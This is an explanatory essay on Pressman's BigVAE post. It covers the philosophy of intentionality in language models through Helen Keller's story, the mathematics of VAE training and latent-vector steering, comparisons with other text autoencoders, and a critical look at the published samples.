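# John David Pressman's "Revealing Intentionality In Language Models Through AdaVAE Guided Sampling"

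## What does the post ask, and why does it turn to Helen Keller?

"Revealing Intentionality In Language Models Through AdaVAE Guided Sampling" is an essay on whether the text a language model writes is about anything. John David Pressman posted it on 20 October 2023 to LessWrong, a forum where much of the informal writing on AI alignment appears. The forum's index page on *Simulator Theory* gives the date and his username, jdp. Pressman had uploaded the model the essay describes nine days earlier, as *BigVAE-Mistral-7B-v0.2* (2023). He claims that ordinary language models already represent what a passage means, and that a little extra training exposes those representations as lists of numbers. He argues that a user can steer the text towards a chosen subject by changing those numbers. Roughly the first half of the essay is philosophy and the rest is code. The main example in the philosophical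 half is Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in infancy.

### Tokens, base models and vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, the sampler, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The simplest sampler, as Count Bayesie's *Making LLMs Better at Creative Writing using Entropy* explains, always takes the most probable token:

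$$w = \arg\max_{v \in V} p(v \mid c)$$

Here *c* is the text so far, *V* is the vocabulary and *w* is the token chosen. Other samplers draw the token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different texts.

Pressman is writing about base models, which have learned only to continue text. Developers feed a base model a huge amount of text and adjust its internal weights to improve its predictions. Assistants such as ChatGPT begin as base models and are then trained further to follow instructions. Without that training, a model given a question may well respond with five more questions, as if the first came from an exam paper.

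A latent vector is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. It is called "latent", meaning hidden, because the numbers do not appear in the text itself. A suitable program can turn them back into words. If the training has gone well, passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and one can average two lists or move gradually from one to the other, which is not possible with the sentences themselves. BigVAE, Pressman's model, compresses each block of 64 tokens into one such vector.

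### Intentionality and the question of lying

Pressman takes his central term from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which defines intentionality as the capacity of a mind, or of a state such as a belief, "to be about, to represent, or to stand for" something. A belief that the kettle is on has intentionality because it is about the kettle. English speakers can confuse intentionality with having an intention, meaning a plan or purpose, but the encyclopedia distinguishes them. Somebody can think about a kettle without intending to do anything with it.

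Pressman accepts the distinction but thinks the two ideas are connected, and his example is the question "Did ChatGPT just lie to me?" To lie, a speaker must have the right answer in mind and give a different one. If the model never represented the right answer, the falsehood was a mistake, so a charge of lying assumes that the model represents things. Representation alone would not prove the charge, because a model could represent the right answer and still output the wrong one through a fault unrelated to deceit. Pressman claims only that having things in mind seems to be a basic requirement for having intentions towards them.

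People make the same assumption about each other. When we ask a friend whether she wants the blue car or the red one, or whether she meant to do something, we presuppose a mind with contents. Behaviourists were the exception. Some denied that inner states exist, while the more moderate, methodological behaviourists accepted that they exist but held that science could not study them because it had no access to them. Pressman observes that most people find this unconvincing, yet adopt something like it when the subject is a language model. He complains of papers arguing that models cannot learn meaning because of how they are built, and of catalogues of the ways models "trick" users into seeing a mind.

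The comparison with behaviourists fits only some of Pressman's targets. Methodological behaviourists set inner states aside because they can't observe them. Someone who argues that training on text alone cannot produce meaning is making a claim about the training, and would still make it if they could see every number inside the model. The comparison does hold as a point about method. A language model's inner states are numbers in a computer's memory, and anyone who has the weights can read and change them. Pressman thinks an experiment could help because researchers have this access.

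He also describes reading an acquaintance a poem that LLaMa 2 70b, a 70-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023, had written about itself. The imagery startled the acquaintance at first. After Pressman explained how the training works, the acquaintance called the poem gorgeous and worth saving, but "just a pattern". Pressman thought, but didn't say, "Aren't we?" If human minds occur in the physical universe, they are patterns too, so the phrase doesn't distinguish models from people.

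Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related case from neuroscience. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself, which the essay calls a close though inexact analogue of predicting the next token. If that is right, learning by prediction does not rule out a mind. Neither argument shows that a language model has one, though, because being a pattern is not enough: a tide table is also a pattern, and nobody thinks it has a mind. Pressman seems aware of this, since he goes on to say that the interesting question is what kind of pattern people are.

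### The character called Mu

The text that Pressman finds hardest to dismiss came from having LLaMa 2 70b write as Mu, a self-aware character. Mu first appeared in published excerpts from experiments in writing with language models by the pseudonymous author Janus. In the passage Pressman reprints, an "I" who is writing addresses an "I" who will read, and mentions the time when the words "came to be in my head". The passage also refers to Mu's "German shepherd memory", which Pressman takes for a pun, since "mu" is the famous answer to a Zen riddle about whether a dog has Buddha-nature.

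Pressman considers three things "the head" could refer to: a human skull with a brain inside it, the matrix of weights that produces the predictions, or an abstract head that exists only in the logic of the text. It is also unclear what "I", "know" and "memory" refer to when Mu uses them, or whether they refer to anything, though a human reader has a definite referent for each.

It is also unclear whose words they are. *Simulator Theory* describes a view on which a large model simulates the processes that produced its training text, including the people who wrote it. On that view, Mu is one of many characters that LLaMa 2 70b can produce, and a fact about what "I" means for Mu need not be a fact about the model. Pressman mentions both the character and the whole system but does not choose between them.

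### Colours that Keller could not see

Pressman turns to Keller because she wrote fluently about senses she lacked. She said she had her own colour scheme, in which pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle breeze, and lilac of faces she had loved. She had two kinds of red, that of warm blood in a healthy body and that of hell and hate. A critic objected that all her knowledge was "hearsay knowledge", and that she wrote about things she couldn't perceive as though she had verified every word. Keller replied that she was like a sailor shipwrecked on an island where the people speak an unknown language. Because they outnumbered her, she had to learn to think in their terms. She suspected that her critic would hardly have understood her if she had kept strictly to her own observations.

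Nobody doubts that Keller's "I" and "you" carried their normal meanings, or that she knew what a hieroglyphic was without having seen one. Pressman concludes by analogy that if Mu's words are about anything, they mean something like what they usually mean, with distortions that come from being Mu. The analogy suggests what the words would mean if they mean anything, but it gives no reason to think they do. Keller could also connect her colour words to much that she did perceive, such as warmth, breath and other people's faces under her hands, whereas a model trained only on text has no such perceptions to connect them to.

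Keller's history is more complicated than this use of it suggests. Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, cites John Macy, who edited her autobiography. Macy reported that more than a year after her breakthrough, Keller still used some words "parrotlike" until she had learned how to use them properly, including words of sound and vision. So the critic had a point about some of her words at some stages. Her case makes it plausible that a speaker who lacks a sense can go from echoing a word to meaning it without ever gaining that sense.

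### The water pump

Pressman also uses the story of how Keller acquired language. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, had been spelling words into her hand with finger signs. Keller copied them but confused "mug" and "milk", and mimed drinking for both. On 5 April 1887, Sullivan took her to the pump, let cold water run over one hand and spelled "water" into the other. Keller dropped the mug and stood still. Then she asked for the names of the ground, the pump, the trellis and Sullivan herself, and within a few hours she had learned about thirty new words. Sullivan believed this was because Keller had finally understood that "everything has a name".

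Pressman infers from how quickly Keller learned words that her mind must already have represented the things they named. To point at the pump and then at the trellis, she had to be able to tell them apart before she had a word for either. Language came quickly because she only needed to place the signs "in the same representation space" as the objects.

One LessWrong reader could not see what the revelation had been, since by Sullivan's account Keller was already pointing at things and patting Sullivan's hand to get their names. Rapaport, who compares Keller's autobiography with the letters Sullivan wrote at the time, gives evidence that strengthens this objection. He reports that by 1 April Keller had 25 nouns and 4 verbs and could ask for some of them. "Water" was on the list, although Sullivan called it a new word in her letter of 5 April.

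Another reader suggested that Keller had taken the finger signs for spelling rather than naming. Someone else developed the idea, saying that each sign was a combination of letters that went with a situation, so when she asked for "water" that morning, she may have wanted the sign for washing. Rapaport had raised the same possibility. Another reply described a range from a cat that rattles its bowl because rattling brings food to a person who knows that language has a name for everything. Keller may have moved a long way along that range when she began asking for the names of things she didn't want brought to her.

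Rapaport's own answer is close to these. Before the pump, Keller could associate a sign with a thing and use it to get what she wanted. At the pump she acquired the *concept* of a name, the idea that some things (finger signs) stand for other things. This answers the puzzled reader's question, but Rapaport suspects that she also learned something about the objects, which creates a difficulty for Pressman. The mug, the milk and the drinking always came together, and she may have experienced them as one undivided event. If so, she also discovered that the event had parts. One reader guessed something similar and called the revelation "modularity".

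Pressman's claim that Keller already divided the world into objects therefore holds only in a weaker form, and the better evidence for it comes from outside the pump episode. By the age of five she could fold and sort clean laundry. To propose hunting for eggs, she would double her hands and put them on the ground, meaning something round in the grass, and her friend always understood. These examples come from Rapaport. They also correct Pressman's remark that she had no means of communicating beyond tantrums and bodily motions, since she had a small working language of gestures. Sullivan wrote a month after the pump episode that "the idea always precedes the word".

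A more serious objection is that Keller was not deaf and blind from birth. A reader raised it, citing an article that put her illness at the age of two. According to the article, children in Soviet schools for the deaf-blind who were born without sight or hearing could learn simple finger-spelled commands and basic tasks such as dressing, but only those who had lost these senses some years after birth learned complex language. Keller fits that pattern badly, because she fell ill earlier than the article stated. She was born on 27 June 1880 and fell ill in February 1882, at nineteen months.

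Helen Keller could see and hear for nineteen months before her illness. By her own later account, the only source for those years, she could say a few words at six months, including "wah-wah" for water. She kept making that sound after the illness and stopped only when she learned to spell the word. She described feeling "a misty consciousness as of something forgotten" at the pump, so she may have been recovering the word rather than learning it for the first time. Her case is therefore poor evidence about how a mind with no history of sight, sound or speech could come to understand meaning, and a language model is much closer to that condition than she was.

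### From "everything has a name" to "every name has a thing"

Writers have cited Keller on both sides of this argument. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules for shuffling symbols, and so appears to understand the language. The Substack essay *Humans understand what AI cannot* holds that Keller's account of her own development agrees with Searle's basic claim. Keller did describe her early finger-spelling as "monkey-like imitation".

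Rapaport draws the opposite lesson. In his view, Keller got out of the room by linking her internal symbols for words to her internal symbols for things. Both kinds of symbol were in her head, so the link between them was itself a relation among symbols, which a computer could also have. This is very close to Pressman's picture of signs and objects in one space. But Rapaport adds that the learner must already understand the things before names can attach to them, as Keller did with water, which she had encountered every day of her life.

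A model trained on text learns names without encountering the things they refer to. Pressman addresses this by reversing Sullivan's phrase. He conjectures that if Keller's breakthrough was that everything has a name, a language model's is that "every name has a thing". In training, the model first learns which words tend to go together. Later it learns to represent the process that produced the words, because that process is much more compact than the words themselves. In a long detective story, for example, counting which words follow which won't reveal who can open the locked study, but a short record of who holds the key will. Pressman calls this underlying structure the "latent logic" of the text. Keller went from things to names, so her life doesn't support the reversed version, which needs evidence from models.

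Pressman uses an idea from engineering to describe what such evidence would look like. An error-correcting code spreads a message over more symbols than it needs, so that a damaged copy is still closer to the right message than to any other. He proposes that meaning arises in a similar way, when discrete words are stretched into a larger continuous space that has points between the words and where a sign can lie near what it stands for.

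Pressman wants more than nearness, though, because a sentence also changes the situation it enters, and the change depends on the situation. "The lights went out" signals the start of a play in a theatre but causes panic in an operating room. He therefore thinks of a sentence as a small program, which must be able to run on more than one input. He wants an encoder that turns a passage into a vector and a decoder that applies the vector to whatever text came before. He argues that if one vector produces a fitting continuation in two unrelated contexts, it carries the latent logic of the passage as well as its wording.

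## How does BigVAE turn a passage into a vector and back?

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a passage into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into words. Training needs no labelled examples because it compares the decoder's output with the original passage and adjusts both networks to reduce the errors.

Pressman wants to steer text by averaging vectors and moving between them, so the points in between must also decode to sensible text. In a plain autoencoder, a point halfway between two vectors may decode to nonsense, because the decoder is trained only on the vectors of real passages, and these can end up scattered anywhere. BigVAE is therefore a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds random noise to the vectors and a penalty that keeps them close together.

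### The noise, the penalty and posterior collapse

The encoder of a VAE does not output a single vector. For each latent number it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the latent vector *z* is a random draw:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here ε is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Because all the randomness is in ε, we can still calculate during training how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result. The decoder has to reproduce the passage from any point near μ.

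Training maximises this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

The passage is *x*, the cloud that the encoder assigns to it is *q(z|x)*, and *p(z)* is the standard normal distribution, which is the same for every passage. The first term is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder gives the original passage a high probability. The second is the KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the cloud is from the standard normal. The KL weight β sets how much that distance counts. For clouds of this shape the divergence works out as:

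$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \left( \mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2 \right)$$

The objective therefore penalizes moving a mean away from zero or shrinking a spread towards zero. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) applied it to sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, and explained that it forces the model to decode a plausible sentence from any point that is reasonably probable under the standard normal.

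The penalty is zero only when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. Every passage then has the same cloud, so *z* gives the decoder no information about the passage. This failure is called posterior collapse. Text models are prone to it because the decoder is itself a language model, which predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the passage as well as from *z*. After "The capital of France is", a good language model can predict the next word without *z*. If the decoder does nearly as well without *z*, training can remove the penalty by making *z* uninformative, with little loss of accuracy. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) describes this as a well-known problem, in which the decoder dominates and the latent variables go unused. A decoder as strong as Mistral 7B makes collapse more likely.

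### The 2022 design that BigVAE adapts

The method comes from *ADAVAE* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. An earlier system called Optimus had joined two different pretrained models and retrained all their weights. Tu and colleagues used GPT-2 as both encoder and decoder and left its original weights unchanged. The decoder is ordinary GPT-2, in which a "causal mask" stops each token from drawing on later ones. The encoder is GPT-2 without the mask, so it can use the whole passage at once. Training changes only small added modules called adapters and the parts that handle *z*, which together have a parameter count equal to 14.66% of the original model's.

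Optimus pooled the encoder's output into one summary and passed it through a linear layer to get a vector. Tu and colleagues replaced this step with Latent Attention. A language model uses attention to combine information from different positions in a text, giving some positions more weight than others. Latent Attention applies this operation once more to the encoder's final output and computes μ and σ from the result. The decoder then receives *z* in every layer, as an extra item that its attention can use.

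To test this component, Tu and colleagues put the pooled linear layer back and trained on Yelp reviews. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 15.49 to 31.01 (lower is better). The mutual information between passage and vector, which measures how much information *z* contains about the text, fell from 7.55 to 3.32. On Yahoo questions and answers, perplexity rose from 14.23 to 19.64 and mutual information fell from 7.49 to 2.32.

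Latent Attention clearly helped prevent collapse, but Tu and colleagues also raised β from 0 to 1 in repeated cycles and set a threshold below which the KL term stopped affecting training. With Latent Attention in place, raising that threshold from 0.05 to 0.5 increased mutual information on Yelp from 1.07 to 7.55. Pressman credits latent attention with "mostly or completely" solving the problem in BigVAE, but gives no measurements. Tu's results can't substitute for such measurements because they come from a much smaller model with 32 latent numbers.

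### Two training phases on Mistral 7B

BigVAE replaces GPT-2 with Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, and replaces the adapters with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* with 16 columns and an *A* with 16 rows together hold about 131,000. BigVAE adds two such sets of matrices to the same frozen Mistral model. One set turns Mistral into the encoder, with the causal mask removed, and the other turns it into the decoder.

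In the first phase, the encoder compresses a span of 64 tokens into a vector of 768 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the span from it. The vector is large enough to identify every token. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so about 15 bits identify each one and 960 bits identify all 64. At 16 bits each, 768 numbers could hold more than twelve times that. But the noise and the KL penalty make fine detail harder to store.

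In the second phase, Pressman freezes the encoder, discards the first decoder's LoRA, and trains a new one, the router, which also receives the text before the encoded span. Given that text and *z*, the router learns to generate the span and then the 64 tokens that follow it. The model card describes the router as part of a planned larger system that would retrieve different LoRAs as needed.

Pressman freezes the encoder because he wants *z* to represent the passage. If the encoder had kept training alongside the router, it could have learned to leave out anything the router could get from the earlier text. In a story about a storm at sea, for example, *z* could have omitted the ship and the storm, leaving an instruction that worked only in that context. With the encoder frozen, *z* keeps the content it had when the first decoder depended on it. Pressman describes this as the difference between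 encoding "representations" and encoding "just operations".

Freezing the encoder fixes what *z* contains, but the router could still rely mainly on the earlier text, which would be a form of collapse. As Pressman describes the training, each vector comes from the span that actually followed the earlier text. Steering often combines a vector with text from a different source, which the router was not trained to do. Pressman still expects the output to centre on the encoded sentence, but he marks this inference with a question mark.

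To write a long text, BigVAE runs in a loop:

1. The encoder turns a 64-token span into *z*.
2. The router reads *z* and the text so far, and writes 128 tokens. The first 64 are its version of the encoded span, and the last 64 are a new span.
3. The program adds the first 64 tokens to the text.
4. The encoder turns the last 64 tokens into a new *z*, and the loop returns to step 2.

Each new span therefore starts as a draft, which the encoder compresses into a vector, *z*, and the router rewrites from that vector. Pressman's steering methods all change *z* before the router rewrites the draft. Any information lost in compression is missing from the rewritten span, so reconstruction quality matters even to someone who only wants to generate text.

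Training BigVAE took little compute. According to the model cards, it used a 1-billion-token sample of RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, and took roughly 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Pressman saved memory by storing Mistral's frozen weights at 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, which reduces the space needed for 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

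### Why averaging failed at first

Averaging vectors did not work in the first version, v0.1. Pressman called it "insufficiently latent" and fixed the problem in v0.2 by raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1. Judging by the training objective, this probably helped because a weak KL penalty lets the encoder place the means of different passages far apart and shrink the spread around each one. The average of two vectors then falls where the decoder has had no training. A stronger penalty draws the distributions together until they overlap, so the decoder learns to handle the space between the means.

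Pressman's code stretches an averaged vector back to a typical length before decoding it, because averaging usually shortens vectors. A random draw from the standard normal in 768 dimensions has a length of about 28 (the square root of 768), but the average of two unrelated draws has a length of about 20.

A higher KL weight (β) can make reconstruction worse. In the extreme case, as *MacTok* (2026) explains for images, strong compression and a large β leave *z* with no information about the input. The effect of a milder penalty varies between models. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) built an autoencoder, LLMAE, on two small language models, then added a KL penalty on the vectors and a second penalty meant to keep the writing fluent. The share of texts that LLMAE reproduced word for word fell from 53.6% to 29.8% on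 Google's Gemma 3, but rose from 92.8% to 96.8% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Neither the post nor the model cards report reconstruction scores for either version of BigVAE, so it is unknown how much the change worsened reconstruction. One LessWrong user who tried the model said it reconstructed text poorly.

### How BigVAE compares with other text autoencoders

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) describes a text autoencoder that researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria released two months before BigVAE. It was developed from a translation model and covers 200 languages. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit for building VAEs from pretrained language models in *LangVAE and LangSpace*. One of the models they tested uses Mistral 7B as its decoder. The table compares these systems with BigVAE and LLMAE. BLEU measures how closely the word sequences in a reconstruction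 match the original, and 100 is a perfect match.

| System | Built on | Latent representation | Training data | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVAE (2023) | Mistral 7B | 768 numbers for 64 tokens | 1-billion-token sample | No published score |
| SONAR (2023) | NLLB 1B, a translation model | 1,024 numbers for a sentence | About 100 billion tokens (estimate) | BLEU 41.7, averaged over 200 languages |
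| LangVAE (2025) | BERT and Mistral 7B | 128 numbers for a short sentence | About 12,500 sentences | BLEU 81 |
| LLMAE (2026) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 256 vectors of 896 numbers for up to 1,024 tokens | 1.4 million texts | 97.4% of news texts word for word |

The scores can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks differ so much. LangVAE's sentences are short statements such as "animals require food to survive", and some of the 200 test sentences came from the training set. Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues had earlier tried a model closer to BigVAE in size in *LlaMaVAE* (2023), with a 7-billion-parameter decoder and 768 latent numbers, but they also trained it on short sentences, averaging 8 to 12 words. BigVAE's 64-token spans are several times longer.

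*Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* estimates that SONAR was trained on 100 billion tokens. The estimate multiplies 100,000 training steps by a million tokens per step, a figure the review describes as somewhat uncertain. If the estimate is right, SONAR was trained on about a hundred times as much text as BigVAE's sample contains.

LLMAE is the closest to BigVAE in training compute. It also uses LoRA, and training took about 22 hours on eight chips. But it stores a text in far more latent numbers, 224 per token at full length compared with BigVAE's 12. When Pathak and colleagues cut its 256 vectors to 64, the Qwen version reproduced none of the test texts exactly, so LLMAE's near-perfect copying with all 256 is weak evidence of what a single vector can do.

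SONAR uses a single vector, and one of its experiments is relevant to BigVAE. Duquenne and colleagues first trained their model only to translate. Its reconstruction score was 28.6 BLEU, and searching for a sentence's translation by nearest vector returned the wrong sentence 1.3% of the time. When they added plain reconstruction to the training, the reconstruction score rose to 94.6, but the search error rose to 15.9%, and from 19.6% to 65.7% on a harder version of the search. One vector could now hold nearly all of a sentence's wording, but the vectors of sentences with the same meaning were less reliably close together.

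BigVAE's encoder was trained on reconstruction alone. The SONAR result shows that a vector can be good enough to rebuild a sentence without being organised by meaning. That result doesn't carry over directly to BigVAE, because BigVAE's noise and KL penalty may discourage its encoder from storing exact wording, and SONAR had neither.

For the final SONAR model, Duquenne and colleagues gave reconstruction a very small weight and trained the model to rebuild sentences from damaged copies. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder further, much as Pressman did in his second phase. This raised the reconstruction score from 32.4 to 41.7 without changing the vectors. Part of the remaining gap comes from harmless paraphrase. In one example, "cautioned" came back as "warned" and "early days" as "early stages".

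Good reconstruction does not guarantee that arithmetic on the vectors will work. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* reports that SONAR's reconstructions were surprisingly good, but describes attempts to add and subtract meanings as "mostly miss". Those trials were few and informal, but they fit Pressman's experience with v0.1, where he could not average the vectors until he strengthened the penalty.

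Meta has since moved further towards training on translation. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) start from a large language model, as Pressman did, but train it to translate and to give a sentence and its translations similar vectors. Their model covers 4,200 language varieties. They also used only English text to train a second language model to work from these vectors, and it could then answer questions about passages in languages it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that the vectors encode more than wording, since a sentence and its translation may have no words in common. Pressman published no comparable test of whether two paraphrases of a passage get similar vectors in BigVAE.

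## How well do the vectors steer what the model writes?

To get a particular continuation from a base model, a user has to write an opening that makes it likely. One LessWrong commenter called this "the problem of the necessity of diegetic interfaces", where "diegetic" describes whatever exists inside a story, such as music that the characters can hear. To establish that a simulated therapist is meeting a client for the first time, the user might have the therapist ask the client's name, but that dictates how the conversation opens. To make a friendly chat end in a quarrel, the user could present it as a log that somebody posted online to complain about the quarrel, but then the people in the chat become the kind of people who post their quarrels online. The user's additions also have to match the style of the text, so someone who can read a nineteenth-century philosopher's prose but can't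 write it will spoil a simulated letter by adding a sentence.

A vector doesn't have to fit the story, because BigVAE's router receives it separately from the text. The commenter guessed that the router would use a vector as general evidence about the coming passage, so the vector of an outline or an instruction might steer the model as effectively as the vector of a sample passage. However, BigVAE's training pairs each vector only with the passage it came from.

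A user can also average several vectors into one. Another reader pointed out that combining prompts instead means joining them end to end, which makes an absurdly long prompt. A user can also gradually phase in the vector of an ending without fixing the ending's exact words.

### Three ways of using a vector

Pressman's simplest method is to encode one short passage, scale the resulting vector to length 25, and give it to the router with an unrelated opening. He says only that 25 is a reasonable value.

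A length of 25 looks a little short, since the lengths of random draws from the standard normal rarely differ from the typical 27.7 by more than 1 or 2. This is probably because the code uses the encoder's mean without adding noise. If the vectors of all passages together match the standard normal, the squared length of the mean and the total variance of the noise add up to 768 on average. A mean of length 25 contributes 625, which leaves 143 for the noise, or a variance of about 0.19 for each of the 768 numbers in the vector.

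The second method, topic guidance, is for writing whole paragraphs of five spans. After each new span, the code replaces its vector *z* with a mixture:

$$z' = 0.75\,z + 0.10\,z_1 + 0.15\,p$$

Here *z*₁ is the vector of the paragraph's first span, and *p* is the average of the vectors of several excerpts from Pressman's own writing. The excerpts he shows cover unrelated subjects, including game players who never ask why they lost and Vodou ancestor cults, so averaging should preserve their shared style. If each vector is the sum of a common style part and an independent subject part, averaging *n* of them leaves the style part unchanged and shrinks the subject part by a factor of √*n*. Pressman reports that mixing in *p* "tends to reliably" produce prose in paragraphs, but doesn't say how often it did.

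Unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and for three perpendicular vectors of equal length the mixture has this fraction of the original length:

$$\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.77$$

The code then scales the mixture up to the average length of the three vectors in it. The result points only 13 to 14 degrees away from *z*, so this guidance makes a small change in direction, which the code repeats at every span.

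Pressman's model card gives a version that steers more forcefully. It mixes the current vector and the topic vector equally, uses the router to generate several continuations, averages their vectors, and then mixes that average with the topic vector at 0.7 to 0.3. This code doesn't rescale the mixtures.

In Pressman's account, guidance helps because many continuations are plausible when a base model starts writing, and each sampled word rules out only some of them. A guidance vector rules out many at once, which leaves fewer chances for the text to drift off topic.

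The third method, guidance annealing, steers towards a chosen ending. With *e* for the vector of the ending, step *k* of ten computes:

$$z'_k = (0.95 - 0.1k)\,z_k + (0.05 + 0.1k)\,e$$

The weights start at 0.85 on the current vector and 0.15 on the ending's vector. The ending's weight becomes the larger one at the fifth step, when the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. At the last step they are −0.05 and 1.05, so the router uses the ending's vector, pushed very slightly away from the current text.

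Pressman says this "essentially" turns generation into a Brownian bridge, which is a random walk whose start and end points are both fixed in advance. The comparison is loose because only the vector is certain to reach its end point. The weights force it there, but the text may still end elsewhere because the router picks words partly at random when it turns the vector into text.

The pull towards the end also follows a different schedule. A ten-step bridge moves on average one tenth of the remaining distance in the first step, one ninth in the second, one eighth in the third, and so on, so it is halfway there after five steps. Pressman's weights pull much harder in the middle. If each new span kept the vector that the router had just used, only about a tenth of the distance would remain after five steps. In practice, the router's new spans drift away again, and the rising weight has to keep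 pulling them back.

### The published samples

For the first method, Pressman encoded a passage about "the waterworks", a strange water park with green oozing water where people go to relax and monsters are rumoured to roam. He applied it to two openings. One is a story about a dreamer who explores "latent space" from a dollar store remembered from childhood. The other is a dialogue in which characters named after Hermes, Kolmogorov and Shannon discuss how much can be predicted from past data.

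In the story, the router wrote about "Weird Phenomenaburgh", a green, oozing place that the dreamer has heard a rumour about. Some form of the original place remains, but it is ominous instead of soothing, and people roam it instead of monsters. The dialogue doesn't mention a park, water or a monster. A speaker asks what this ooze is, says that people "ooze latent information" under stress, and adds that "so-called rumors hold a miraculous power over us".

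Pressman counts both as fitting interpretations of one idea. The outputs suit their surroundings, since the second is a line of dialogue with a speaker's label. But the router receives the opening as well as the vector, and an ordinary language model would also have continued the dialogue as dialogue. The vector's visible contribution is mostly vocabulary. In the source, rumours "hold" that something is true, while in the dialogue they "hold" power over people. The two words stayed together but their meaning changed, which looks more like copied wording than a shared idea.

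The sample of topic guidance begins with a narrator looking down on a Mars colony from a shuttle. In the guiding passage, the narrator mumbles an answer to a fellow passenger as they descend past domes, aquaponics labs and small spherical forests. The continuation is recognisably prose and stays with the colony for two long paragraphs. It mentions dome farms and the VR tour from the opening, but leaves out the mumbled answer and the descent. The narrator gets a "domain citizenship" lasting 48 hours, then turns out to be the overseer of the whole domain. The opening already mentions Mars, the domes and the VR tour, so it is hard to tell how much the vectors contributed. Pressman found unguided sampling from BigVAE "mediocre", but he prints no unguided version of this passage.

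In the model card, Pressman gives a sample from the heavier-handed version, a story in which characters train a neural network and look for a "second arago spot". The story stays on its subject, but by the end the characters do little except repeat to each other that somebody has found the second arago.

Guidance annealing had the hardest task. Pressman started from the Hermes dialogue and chose an ending in which "you" is the most powerful word in English, a theorem that creates a self in any mind capable of understanding it. Over ten spans the dialogue turns to sentence predictors and theorems, and then to the word "yes". Near the end, "yes" is "the most powerful word in a theorem's vocabulary", and a mind capable of comprehending its logic will believe its premise. The output keeps nearly all of the target sentence's frame, including "most powerful word", "theorem", "logic" and "a mind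 capable of comprehending", but it replaces "you" with "yes" and loses the claim that the word creates a self. The text also becomes repetitive as the guidance grows, with "yes" appearing several times in one sentence.

### The rain sentence and the complaint of cherry-picking

One LessWrong reader liked the idea but did not find the examples compelling. The reader argued that judging whether the router has decoded a vector well becomes very subjective when a sample is as abstract as the Hermes dialogue. Pressman replied that text VAEs had received very little optimisation compared with ordinary language models, and that people should take his results as a lower bound. For example, he hadn't yet tried classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that compares the model's output with and without the guide and exaggerates the difference.

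Pressman also posted a simpler test. The opening describes a little girl walking her dog on a clear day. In the encoded passage, a first-person narrator describes a spring downpour that soaks her clothes through and fills the streets, and she is happy because she likes rain. Pressman ran the test four times, and the reader graded the results.

| Run | What happens | Echoes of the source | Reader's grade |
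|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The girl admires the turf, and the dog walks away from her | "every part", "happy because" | Not very good |
| 2 | They pass apple trees, and she gets wet at a spring | "every part", "spring", "getting wet" | Okay |
| 3 | Rain interrupts the walk, the girl dances and the dog gets soaked | "torrential", "every part", "streets", "soaked" | Good |
| 4 | The sun is too strong, and she goes home | "every part", "streets" | Not very good |

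It rains in only one of the four runs, but the phrase "every part" appears in all of them, including the odd "every part of her parts". In the second run, "spring" has changed from a season to a source of water. In the fourth, "torrential" seems to have become "tormenting", a word with a similar spelling but a different meaning. In every run the girl is pleased and the text gives a reason, as the source does, so more than vocabulary carries over. Pressman also pointed out the change from the narrator's "I" to the girl's "she", which he saw as the ability to take something observed in one context and reapply it in another. But the opening is in the third person, so a language model would probably write "she" whatever vector it received.

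The user who found BigVAE's reconstructions poor wrote that its vectors did not steer text very well either, and suspected that Pressman had cherry-picked his samples, but said the fault might be in how they were running the code. The rain test is evidence against deliberate cherry-picking, since Pressman posted two poor results along with the good one. It also supports the user's impression of how the model normally performs. But four runs are too few to establish a success rate, since one success in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. For the same reason, "lower bound" is too strong a description of the samples, which show that steering sometimes works but don't provide the measured score that a lower bound would need.

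### Comparisons that Pressman did not run

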